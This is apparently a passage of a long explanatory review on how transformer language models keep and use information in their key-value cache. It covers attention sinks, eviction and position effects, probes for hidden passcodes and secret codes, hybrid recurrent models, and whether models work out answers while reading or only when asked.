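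Xiao and colleagues explain this by the rule that a head's weights must add up to 1. Even when no earlier token matches the query well, the head has to put its weight somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which nearly every later position can attend to. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a model that gave its first token 46.7% of its attention on average and 83% in one layer. By the formula above, blocking a token with those weights would multiply all the other weights by about 1.9 and 5.9, respectively.

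Our coin story has this problem because the source is its first sentence. If we hide that sentence, the model loses both the sink and the evidence, and either loss could cause a wrong answer. We can fix this by putting neutral text first and keeping it available in every condition. The neutral text can't pass on the evidence, because its positions come before the source and cannot attend to it. This matters because Rizwan and colleagues also mention the view that models store information in sinks for later use.

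Losing the sink harms some models more than others. In tests with a cache of 2,048 entries, restoring the first four tokens lowered perplexity from 460 to 15 in MPT-7B but only from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon-7B. Newer designs can weaken the sink, but they don't always. Rizwan and colleagues report that adding a gate to the attention output cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in earlier work, but they couldn't reproduce the effect in models of about a million parameters. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a separate, learned sink absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

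DeLise and Cromelin's rolling cache keeps no sinks. The models still scored perfectly while the code was in reach, so they could choose the right answer soon after losing the start of the text. But choosing among four options is much easier than predicting every token of a book, and the damage may grow as the text continues.

Removing entries can also change the distances between tokens. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score depends on

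$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q \cdot R_{j-i}\, k$$

so only the distance between the two positions counts. Suppose the second "Tara" is at position 20 and a word in the question is at position 60. We evict 11 earlier tokens, and the software numbers new tokens by counting the entries left in the cache. The word in the question now gets position 49, but the old key still has the rotation for position 20. The distance has shrunk from 40 to 29, although nobody removed anything between the two.

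After removing text, we can either leave a gap in the position numbering, as Zhou and colleagues do when they hide a record, or rotate the remaining keys to match their new positions. Xiao and colleagues store the keys before rotation and rotate them at each step according to their place in the cache. The values need no correction. When Li moved cached text to a new position, the model's decisions agreed with a full run in 78% of cases with the rotation corrected and 18% without.

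A restart shortens the text, which changes both the positions and the contents of the later entries. Zhou and colleagues separated these effects, starting from a cache in which they had hidden the old records. In one version, they removed the hidden entries and moved the later ones up without changing their contents. In the other, they kept every position fixed but recomputed the later entries without the old records. They asked three models 600 questions about the earlier facts. Moving the entries changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.2 points, while recomputing them lowered it by 20 to 41 points. On this task, at least, shifted positions can't explain much of the accuracy lost in a restart.

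Even with the sinks and positions intact, a model may respond badly to a cache unlike anything in its training. Zhou and colleagues tested this with records such as a duration of 12 hours, followed by an update that changed the number to 18 and told the model to use the earlier unit. When they hid the first record, two Gemma models kept generating until they reached the 256-token limit in 117 of 120 answers. In 103 of these, the model gave the complete correct quantity first and then failed to stop. The scoring required a proper ending, so it counted those answers as failures. Checking for lost information therefore requires reading the answers as well as the scores.

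### Hiding something irrelevant

The usual control is to remove the same number of irrelevant tokens. Zhou and colleagues added a neutral note to each history and hid as many of its tokens as they hid from the source. With the note partly hidden, all eight models gave complete answers to 59 or 60 of the 60 questions about duration and other quantities. The Gemma models therefore failed to stop because they lost that particular record, not because the context had a gap of that size. In another test, the researchers placed records of people's movements within 32,000 tokens of book text. Hiding the records reduced three models' correct answers by 17 to 25 per 100 questions about the past, while hiding the same amount of unrelated text changed the count by at most three.

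Swapping needs a similar control. Li transplanted the eight later positions with the largest effect on the decision and reproduced 74 to 79% of the change in three models, while eight random positions reproduced at most 3.5%. In a replication on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the selected positions reproduced 95% of the change, but random positions reproduced 48%. The 95% is therefore much weaker evidence that a few special positions carry the information than it would seem without the control.

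Blocking two passages with the same number of tokens can raise the remaining attention weights by different amounts. Suppose the source and the neutral note each have ten tokens, but the source receives half of a head's attention and the note receives 2%. Blocking the source doubles the remaining weights, while blocking the note raises them by only about 2%. To match this increase as well as the token count, an experimenter could measure how much attention the source receives from the question and choose irrelevant tokens with a similar share.

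## Does information survive once its source has been removed?

Some information survives. Models have answered questions from cache entries after losing all access to the source, but they recover anywhere from nearly everything to nothing, depending on the model, the distance and what the question asks for.

### Summaries whose cache entries matter

In Kontonis and colleagues' test of Memento, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8% when the model recomputed the cache entries for its summaries without the reasoning they summarised. In Memento's training data, a block of reasoning averages about 1,150 tokens and a summary averages 194.

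The model attempted each of the 30 problems 64 times in normal use but only 8 times with restart, giving 1,920 and 240 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard errors of the two scores are about 1.1 and 3.2 points. The 15.3-point gap between the scores is then about 4.5 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 problems, though, the gap could be quite different on another set.

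The gap also doesn't measure how much a single summary's entries contribute. After each restart, the model continues from different entries and may write different later blocks and summaries. A typical mathematics solution in the training data has nine blocks, so small losses could add up.

Part of the gap may also arise because the model wasn't trained on recomputed entries. Training a second model with restarts throughout would help show how much of it this explains. This is feasible, since systems such as InftyThink already train models to continue from the text of a summary alone.

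### A passcode that the summary never mentions

To find out what the summaries' cached keys and values contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing solutions. They left the wording of the summaries unchanged and unrelated to the passcode. They trained a probe to read the digits from the cached keys and values of one summary at a time. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

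| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First summary, before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second summary, which could attend to the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third summary, which could not | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first summary is a check on the procedure. It comes before the passcode, so a score above 10% would have meant that the digits were leaking into the test some other way. The third summary could attend to the second summary and to a third block, whose tokens could also attend to the second summary. The third summary's entries must therefore have received the digits through other positions.

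Little information about the passcode reached the third summary. The probe's score of 26.7% there is what we would expect if it could read about 19% of the digits and guessed the rest. If its errors were independent, it would get a whole passcode right about once in 740 attempts, compared with about once in 8 or 9 at the second summary.

The signal was also much stronger in the last layer than in the fourth. At the third summary in Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 10.8% on the fourth layer's entries and 26.5% on those of the last layer, the 36th. Only attention heads in the last layer can read that layer's entries, so the model has almost no computation left to use what they fetch. But the third summary must have picked up the digits in earlier layers, so some of the second summary's entries in those layers held them too. The probe covered only the fourth and last layers, so we don't know how strong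 the signal was in between.

Kontonis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with four layers and 810,000 parameters, trained on blocks of digits and running sums. The probe scored 26.2% one block after the digits, 21.4% two blocks after and about 13% seven blocks after. During training, the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95% while the probe's score stayed at 17 to 19%. They conclude that the leak comes from the architecture, not training. If the model had been learning to use the leaked digits, we might have expected the signal to grow.

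The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, so the probe shows that a summary's entries can contain details its words leave out, but not that such details caused the 15-point gap. One test would be to keep a summary's wording, replace its entries with ones computed after a different block, and see whether the next reasoning steps follow from that block.

### A secret code in a rolling cache

In DeLise and Cromelin's experiments, the model itself has to use the surviving information. Each prompt began with a phrase such as "The secret code is: ER", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompt did not list the four options. They ran 100 trials for each model and each position of the code.

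The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. When they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, with the code one position before them, they averaged 24.4% accuracy, so the models could not work out the answer from the question or the filler.

All five models scored 100% with the rolling cache at that position, but the last token of the prompt could still attend to the code. One position further back, it no longer could, and the models' scores began to differ. The table also includes a version with a longer definition, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:".

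| Model | Short definition, code 2 positions outside | Long definition, 2 outside | Long definition, 10 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, guessing has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the smallest model's 32% could be luck. The other four models clearly recovered some information in the first column.

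But these high scores are weaker evidence of storage than they look, because the cache drops only one position per token. When the code is two positions outside the last 512 tokens, only the final token has lost access to it. As when a block starts too late, a model could still retrieve the code after reading "What is the secret code?" and pass it to the final token. When the code is ten positions outside, the last nine tokens have lost access, which is nearly all of the question, and Llama's score has already fallen to 56%.

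The longer definition also allows a different test, in which the code stays in the cache but the words that explain it are gone. When the code was the first of the last 512 tokens, and so visible in both cases, the models averaged 95.8% with the rolling cache and 40.2% when they recomputed the window. In Tara's story, this would be like keeping "17" after losing "Tara had". A recomputed entry at "17" could represent only a number, while the original entry could also represent that this is how many coins Tara had. DeLise and Cromelin call this "contextualized representations as carriers", and all five models benefited from it.

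The term "latent information relay" refers to cases where the code is no longer in the cache either. Some later position must then hold enough information about the code for the model to choose it, but the experiments don't identify which one.

### How far can information travel?

The limit of $L(W-1)$ positions for $L$ layers, which we met earlier, comes from adding up the reach of each layer. A window of $W$ positions, including the current one, spans $W-1$ steps. Let $R_l$ be the greatest distance from which a position can have received information after $l$ layers. Then

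$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

In the rolling cache, each new token attends to 512 stored positions as well as itself, so the limit is slightly higher, at $LW$. For 32 layers, that is 16,384 positions instead of 16,352.

DeLise and Cromelin tested longer distances by separating the definition from the code. The text first defines the secret as whatever follows a certain marker. After 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker appears, immediately followed by the code, and more filler comes before the question. In the hardest trials, the code was 32 to 256 positions outside the last 512 tokens, so the model had lost access to it before the question began. That makes these trials a much cleaner test of storage.

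With fewer than 512 tokens of filler between definition and code, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% in these trials and Mistral 54.2%. With 512 or more, Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each average at 512 or more tokens covers 1,200 trials, so even Mistral's result is well above chance. Mistral would get this score if it had the answer in a fifth of the trials and guessed in the rest. Glimmer would get its score if it had the answer in about half.

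The code was at most 767 tokens before the end of the prompt, and the definition was about 1,800. Information can move up to 512 positions per layer, so it needs two layers to reach the final token from the code and four from the definition. All five models have many more layers than that, so this limit can't explain why three of them failed.

DeLise and Cromelin use "long-range transmission" to describe information crossing a gap of at least one window between definition and code. The evidence that the code survived is stronger than the evidence that its definition did. The code looks out of place among sentences about trees and roads, so a model might output it when asked for a secret code even without the definition. DeLise and Cromelin did not run the rolling cache on prompts without the definition. Glimmer's drop from 95.4% to 62.9% suggests that the definition helped, because the code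 was equally far from the question in both groups. However, a longer gap also means a longer run without attention sinks, which could lower the score by itself.

In their published designs, Mistral uses sliding windows in every layer, and Glimmer has three layers with a 2,048-token window for every layer with full attention. A model trained with such windows might learn to pass information along, but these two models also differ from the others in size, training data and number format. To test this, DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models with and without a rolling cache.

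### A hidden value and a hidden link

Zhou and colleagues took their histories of updated durations and other quantities and asked models to write out the old value instead of picking it from four options. All eight models answered all 240 questions correctly when the old record was visible, but only 8 to 16% when it was hidden.

Even those few correct answers probably came from the visible text. In the half of the questions where the later record stated its quantity in full, every model answered exactly 20 of 120 correctly. In exactly 20 of the 120 histories, the later record confirms the old value instead of changing it. If those are the 20 correct answers, no model recovered any value that appeared only in the hidden record.

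Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the rolling-cache results. Choosing among four codes can reveal a trace too weak for the model to write out the answer, and the prompts for the quantity task let the model answer "UNKNOWN". The phrase "The secret code is" also marks the code as important from the start, whereas nothing marks an old duration as worth keeping.

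Two of the eight models are versions of Gemma 4 in which five out of six layers use sliding windows. They scored 8.3% on these questions, no better than the others. Sliding windows are therefore not enough to make a model retain a plain value, at least on this task.

Links between facts survived much better. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The researchers hid the record naming Mignola as creator and asked who employed the original creator. "Dark Horse Comics" was still visible, but no visible text connected it with Abe Sapien. The table shows accuracy on the 600 questions of this kind described earlier.

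| Model | Old record visible | Old record hidden, later entries kept | Old record hidden, later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

The kept entries preserved most of the models' ability to answer, probably because the model could attend to the link while it processed "Dark Horse Comics". The entries there may therefore represent the employer of Abe Sapien's creator and not just a company. World knowledge can't explain the whole difference between the last two columns, because the difference persisted on questions that each model got wrong without any history.

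In 520 of the 600 cases, the right answer still appeared in the visible text, and almost all of the loss from recomputing came from those cases. This fits the failure on hidden durations. The surviving information seems to help a model choose the right name among those it can still read, but hardly helps it produce a name or number that is no longer visible.

Information that survives can also cause mistakes. Recomputing the later entries raised accuracy on questions about the current employer from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The old link had apparently been interfering with the new one.

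The kept entries gave no visible advantage on questions about earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. When the researchers hid the full text of every version except the last, complete answers fell from 68.3% to 14.1% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 54.9% to 10.4% in Gemma 4 26B. Deleting the old versions and recomputing the rest gave higher scores, 21.3% for Qwen and 22.2% for Gemma. Some of the loss came from unfinished answers. With the old versions hidden, Gemma reached the token limit in 64.4% of its answers, so the scores understate what the model could still produce.

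### When the text states a conclusion from the hidden fact

A conclusion can also survive as text. Zhou and colleagues wrote 50 histories in which a rule assigns one route to each of two zones. In each history, an early record gives the zone, a note states the route that follows from it, and a later record changes the zone, which makes the note out of date. The model then has to apply the rule again to find the current route.

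With everything visible, Llama-3.1-70B found the current route in only 18 of the 50 histories. Hiding the old zone raised this to 46, and also hiding the note containing the conclusion raised it to 50. When a neutral note replaced the conclusion, the model got 49 right with everything visible, so the written conclusion was misleading it. Llama-3.2-3B got 12 right with everything visible, 9 with the old zone hidden, and 25 with only the note hidden. The conclusion still misled this smaller model when the fact behind it was hidden. The other six models made no mistakes on the current route in any condition, so their results don't show whether the note affects them.

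A model that names the old zone has not necessarily retained it, because there are only two zones and it can deduce the old one from the new one. With the neutral note, Gemma 4 31B named the old zone in all 50 histories when the researchers hid the record at the question. When they also recomputed the later entries without the record, the model named the old zone in only 8 histories and answered "UNKNOWN" in the other 42. The model could have deduced the answer in both cases, so Zhou and colleagues treat the drop as a change in how the model responds, not as a measure of what it retained.

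### Models with a recurrent state

Michalak's *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers* describes a 2025 experiment by Zani and colleagues on RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid Google model with about two recurrent layers for each attention layer. When they switched off all the attention heads while the model generated its answer, it could no longer retrieve anything from the prompt, even though we might expect the recurrent state to supply a fact that attention can't reach.

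Michalak repeated the test in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen and extended it to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The prompts, up to 4,096 tokens long, consisted of essays with one inserted sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco. Without attention, all three models scored zero when asked for the information in that sentence. Writing the context and question twice, a method that helps purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

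Switching off attention also damages other abilities. In Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, the paper that grew out of the thesis, it cost Jamba about 42 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A more selective experiment blocked only the inserted sentence in RecurrentGemma-2B, either while the model processed the prompt or while it generated the answer. The results fill the same four cells as our earlier grid:

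| | Prompt could attend to the sentence | Prompt could not attend to it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer can attend to the sentence | 50.3% | 63.0% |
| Answer cannot attend to it | 3.7% | 0.0% |

These are average scores with credit for partial answers, so 3.7% doesn't mean that 3.7% of the answers were right. The prompt included the question, so the question's tokens could collect information from the sentence before the block began. Even so, and with the recurrent state intact, the model recovered almost nothing. The carriers also didn't improve the score when the answer could attend to the sentence.

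Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they hid the old records, Qwen3.8-27B kept its recurrent states but named the earlier quantity in only 10.4% of cases, within the range of the models without such states.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B process a context, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. When the question asked for a value from a small dictionary or an item from a list, the attention cache alone preserved 64 to 98% of normal accuracy, while the recurrent state alone preserved none. This result does not mean that the recurrent state holds nothing useful.

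For an instruction such as "Answer only in French", the results were reversed. With only the recurrent state, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy in using the right language. With only the attention cache, they almost never used it. When asked, they could still correctly say that the instruction was to answer in French, but they replied to ordinary questions in English.

The recurrent state also seems to keep the general subject of a text without the exact words. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models tended to answer that "sleep" had been on the list when they had only this state, but correctly answered that it had not when they had only the attention cache.

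Discarding half of a model's memory puts it in a situation it never met in training, which could itself cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves came from ordinary runs. The two contexts contained different values for the same dictionary entry and instructions to answer in different languages. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the value from the context that supplied the attention cache and the language from the context that supplied the recurrent state.

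The recurrent state may also contribute to exact retrieval, though it can't supply the answer alone. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), attention retrieves the answer in hybrid models, but the recurrent state carries the target of the search and helps build the query that attention uses to find it.

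## Does a model work out answers as it reads, or wait until it is asked?

If a model can still answer a question about Tara after the first sentence about her is removed, the remaining cache entries may contain the computed result, 12, or only copies of 17 and 5. To find out which, researchers look for the position and layer where a result first forms, then change it there and check whether the answer changes too.

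In this work, "early" can mean that a result forms at a position before the question (early in the text) or in one of the lower layers (early in depth). Only a result that is early in the text can be a standing state. If the 12 first appears in layer 10 at the last word of the question, the model still didn't work it out until it was asked.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Some of the clearest evidence that models do some of the work before the question comes from experiments on models that are now old and small. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. They ended the stories with "John feels very" and compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

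Near the end of the story, two important attention heads attended heavily to the comma after "John hates parties", although a comma has no sentiment of its own. To measure the commas' influence, the researchers replaced value vectors with ones from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so the model couldn't compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the phrases and their commas reduced the difference between the two scores by 75%. Replacing only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%. About half of the information about John's feelings therefore reached the answer through the commas.

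The punctuation mattered more when the preference was further away. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them when no extra text followed each preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. When they removed a direction in the residual stream that encodes sentiment from every token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the single direction seems to have captured most of what mattered at the commas in this test. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026)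 warns, however, that a single direction may not capture sentiment fully.

The comma might hold only a copy of "hates", not a conclusion drawn from it. A smaller experiment on GPT-2 suggests that models do more than copy. In phrases such as "You never fail", the vector at "fail" was negative after the first layer and positive by the tenth. The model had combined the word with its negation without being asked a question. But this happened at the word itself, so it doesn't show what the model later stores at punctuation.

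### A task compressed into one vector

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model reduces the examples to a single vector that represents the rule. They gave several models a set of examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one.

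Across 18 tasks, including translation and naming capitals, models given the saved vector in place of the examples kept about 80 to 90% of their normal accuracy. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. The saved vector could not have contained the answer for corn, because the model had computed that vector for plum.

Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place but inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases. In two other pairs of tasks, its answers matched the vector's task in 77% and 95% of cases. So the model mostly relied on the rule compressed into the vector, even though it could still attend to the examples.

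Hendel and colleagues took the vector from the arrow after the query, where the model was about to answer. The model had worked out the rule by that point, but not necessarily earlier. It may have formed the rule while processing the examples, or formed it again at each arrow.

Newer models seem to form the task representation when they need it to answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the transplant with Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and also tried other positions in the prompt, such as the line break before the answer. Only vectors from the colon immediately before the answer reliably restored the task. Yet a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the vectors at nearly every position tested.

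The probe's success is weak evidence for a stored rule, because the words in a prompt often reveal the task. The failed transplants are also inconclusive, because each moved the vector from a single position, and a model may spread a rule over several. This may happen in two counting tasks, where vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the models reached with the examples themselves.

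Even a task vector that works may be close to the raw evidence. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found that the lower layers of Gemma-2 2B build a representation of each example, using information from the examples before it, and the higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. On this account, the model processes the examples as it reads but identifies the task later.

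### When does a model stop needing its examples?

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, measured how far up the layers a model still depends on its prompt. They gave four models, all now several generations old, examples of translation between English and French, followed by a new sentence to translate. They blocked all attention to the examples, and in some runs to the instructions as well, from a chosen layer upward, but left the new sentence visible. They repeated the test with the block starting one layer higher each time.

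When the block started in the lowest layers, the models could hardly translate. As its starting point moved up through the middle layers, translation quality rose steeply, with jumps of more than 20 points in BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Quality levelled off near its normal value around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B, and between about layers 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama 7B, depending partly on the direction of translation.

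Sia and colleagues also blocked the new sentence, to check whether the models had simply stopped needing attention by the middle layers. The models then needed attention up to a much higher layer, and GPT-Neo and Llama never quite regained their normal quality. So from the middle layers upward, the models could do without the examples, but not without attention altogether.

Sia and colleagues call this depth the point of "task recognition". It comes early in the model's layers rather than early in the text, because the lower layers can still read the examples for every new word. A model could identify the task again for each word it writes and still produce these results. To show that it carries the rule forward, an experiment would have to block access to the examples in every layer. The best layers for transplanting task vectors in Gemma 3 were also mostly in the middle, so the depth at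 which models recognise a task seems to have changed little.

### Mental arithmetic at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied a calculation much like Tara's. They gave Llama-3-8B problems such as 42 + 20 − 15, which it answers in a single token. A model that calculates as it reads could add 42 and 20 before it reaches 15 and store 62 at one of the positions in between.

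The researchers made this impossible. In roughly the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they replaced each position's vector with its average over many problems that had the same token there. The average at "20" still encodes the number 20 and that this is an arithmetic problem, but nothing about 42. In the later layers, every position except the last could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. The last position could attend to the others in just two layers, and the rest of the calculation had to happen there without further input from them.

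With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that it normally got right, and 94.4% of problems like 42 + 20 − 15. It therefore doesn't need a stored partial sum for either kind of problem. The unrestricted model may still compute one as a redundant second method.

The result doesn't extend to all arithmetic. When the subtraction came before the addition, as in 42 − 20 + 15, Llama-3-8B kept only 31% of its correct answers under the same restrictions, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 97%. On simple multiplications, the two models kept 71% and 50% respectively. These problems also end as soon as the last number has appeared, whereas in Tara's story, the sentences about the harbour and the weather give the model many more positions at which it could subtract before the question.

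### Boxes whose contents change

Longer stories in which the facts keep changing give a model more reason to work out answers as it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses stories about seven boxes containing objects such as a clock or a peach. Operations add objects, remove them or move them between boxes, and the text then ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". A model that works as it reads would update a box after each operation, while a model that waits would collect everything relevant to Box 1 when it reaches that final phrase.

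The researchers first trained probes on the final word, "the". One set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the story, it was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and it was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at the end of the text, the model represented the contents of that box much better than the contents of all seven.

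This doesn't rule out early updates, because a model could store each box's contents at a different position and fetch only what it needs. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". By then the model has all the information it needs to update that box.

| Where the probe reads in CodeLlama-13B | Share of the box's objects it found | Share of the objects it reported that were really there |
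|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 29% | 13% |
| Final "the" | 63% | 57% |

The updated contents were much easier to find after the question than before it. However, the researchers probed the operations only in the last layer, and later positions can make little or no use of what appears there. The test could have missed any contents stored in the middle layers.

Another weakness is that the prompts in the probing experiments contained no worked examples. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents correctly in only 26 to 56% of cases, depending on how often the box had changed. With two examples, it was correct in 57 to 91%. The model may use a different method when it performs well.

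Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks a removed object at the object's own token, for instance at "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2". When they erased this mark, the jar often reappeared in the answer. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. The mark the model uses therefore records that the jar was removed, but not from which box. The researchers predicted that this would cause errors and tested the prediction with 300 stories of each of three kinds. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

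| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

A model with an accurate, up-to-date list for each box would not make these mistakes. But the model does do some work early, since it adds the mark before the question arrives. The mark is more like a note on the evidence than an updated state, and the model combines such notes when it has to answer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes looking up past tokens, which attention does very well, from maintaining a state that changes with each event.

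### Looking back for the answer

Notes of this kind also appear when models answer questions about what characters believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

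According to Prakash and colleagues' analysis of Llama-3-70B, the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it combines the labels for Carla, the cup and the drink into one entry. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find this entry and retrieve the drink's label, "second". It then uses that label to find the second drink and copy the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

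To test this, they took the vector at the last position from another story, where Carla came first and her drink was tea. They put it into the original run, one layer at a time. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. The transplanted vector must have contained something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". After layer 56 of 80, the same transplant changed the answer to "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word.

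Here the model links Carla, the cup and the coffee as it reads, but selects the answer only when asked. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is efficient because many different questions could follow. The model can store useful information where it will be easy to find, instead of preparing an answer to every possible question.

The model also seems to wait for the question before working out what one character learns from watching another. In some stories, a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Transplanting this sentence's vectors in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, while transplanting those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the researchers had to transplant both. This suggests that the model retrieves the information about who can see whom at the question's tokens, and adjusts Bob's beliefs only then.

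Lookbacks may also explain Zhou and colleagues' finding, from the previous section, that models almost never recovered a hidden duration but could often still use a hidden link to a name that remained visible. A label such as "the second drink" is of little use if the model can no longer attend to the drink.

### A state at every position

Transformers can compute an updated state at every step if their training demands it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mostly Pythia-160M, to follow three or five objects through 100 reshuffles. The models had to output the current order after each one. If $a_t$ is the reshuffle at step $t$ and $s_t$ the order after it, then

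$$s_t = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t$$

The researchers found no evidence that the models computed each new order by applying $a_t$ to the previous order, $s_{t-1}$. With that method, each update could start only after the one before it finished, so 100 reshuffles would need about 100 layers.

Some models instead used what the researchers call an associative algorithm. It relies on the fact that the grouping of reshuffles makes no difference, so $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. The first layer combines neighbouring reshuffles into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. If $h_{t,l}$ is the product that position $t$ holds after layer $l$, then

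$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

Each layer doubles the number of reshuffles that the product covers, until it reaches back to the start of the sequence. Seven layers are enough for 100 reshuffles, because $2^7 = 128$.

Other models added a shortcut based on parity. Any reshuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is always the same for a given reshuffle. A model can find the parity of the whole sequence in just a few layers, because it only has to count the odd reshuffles and can ignore their order. With five objects, knowing the parity cuts the possible orders from 120 to 60. The model then works out which of these is correct using a procedure similar to the associative one.

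To tell the two methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first reshuffle of a sequence, then restored the original vectors from the start up to a chosen position, one layer at a time. In models with the associative algorithm, the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, because information about the first reshuffle had moved to later positions. In models with the shortcut, restoring the vectors in a middle region brought back part of the answer but left its parity wrong, because these models had already computed the parity elsewhere.

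Other evidence supported this division. In the models that used the shortcut, probes could decode the parity from intermediate layers, and some early attention heads attended specifically to odd reshuffles. On sequences longer than those in training, these models still got the parity right at lengths where they had started getting the order wrong. The researchers caution that such patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm.

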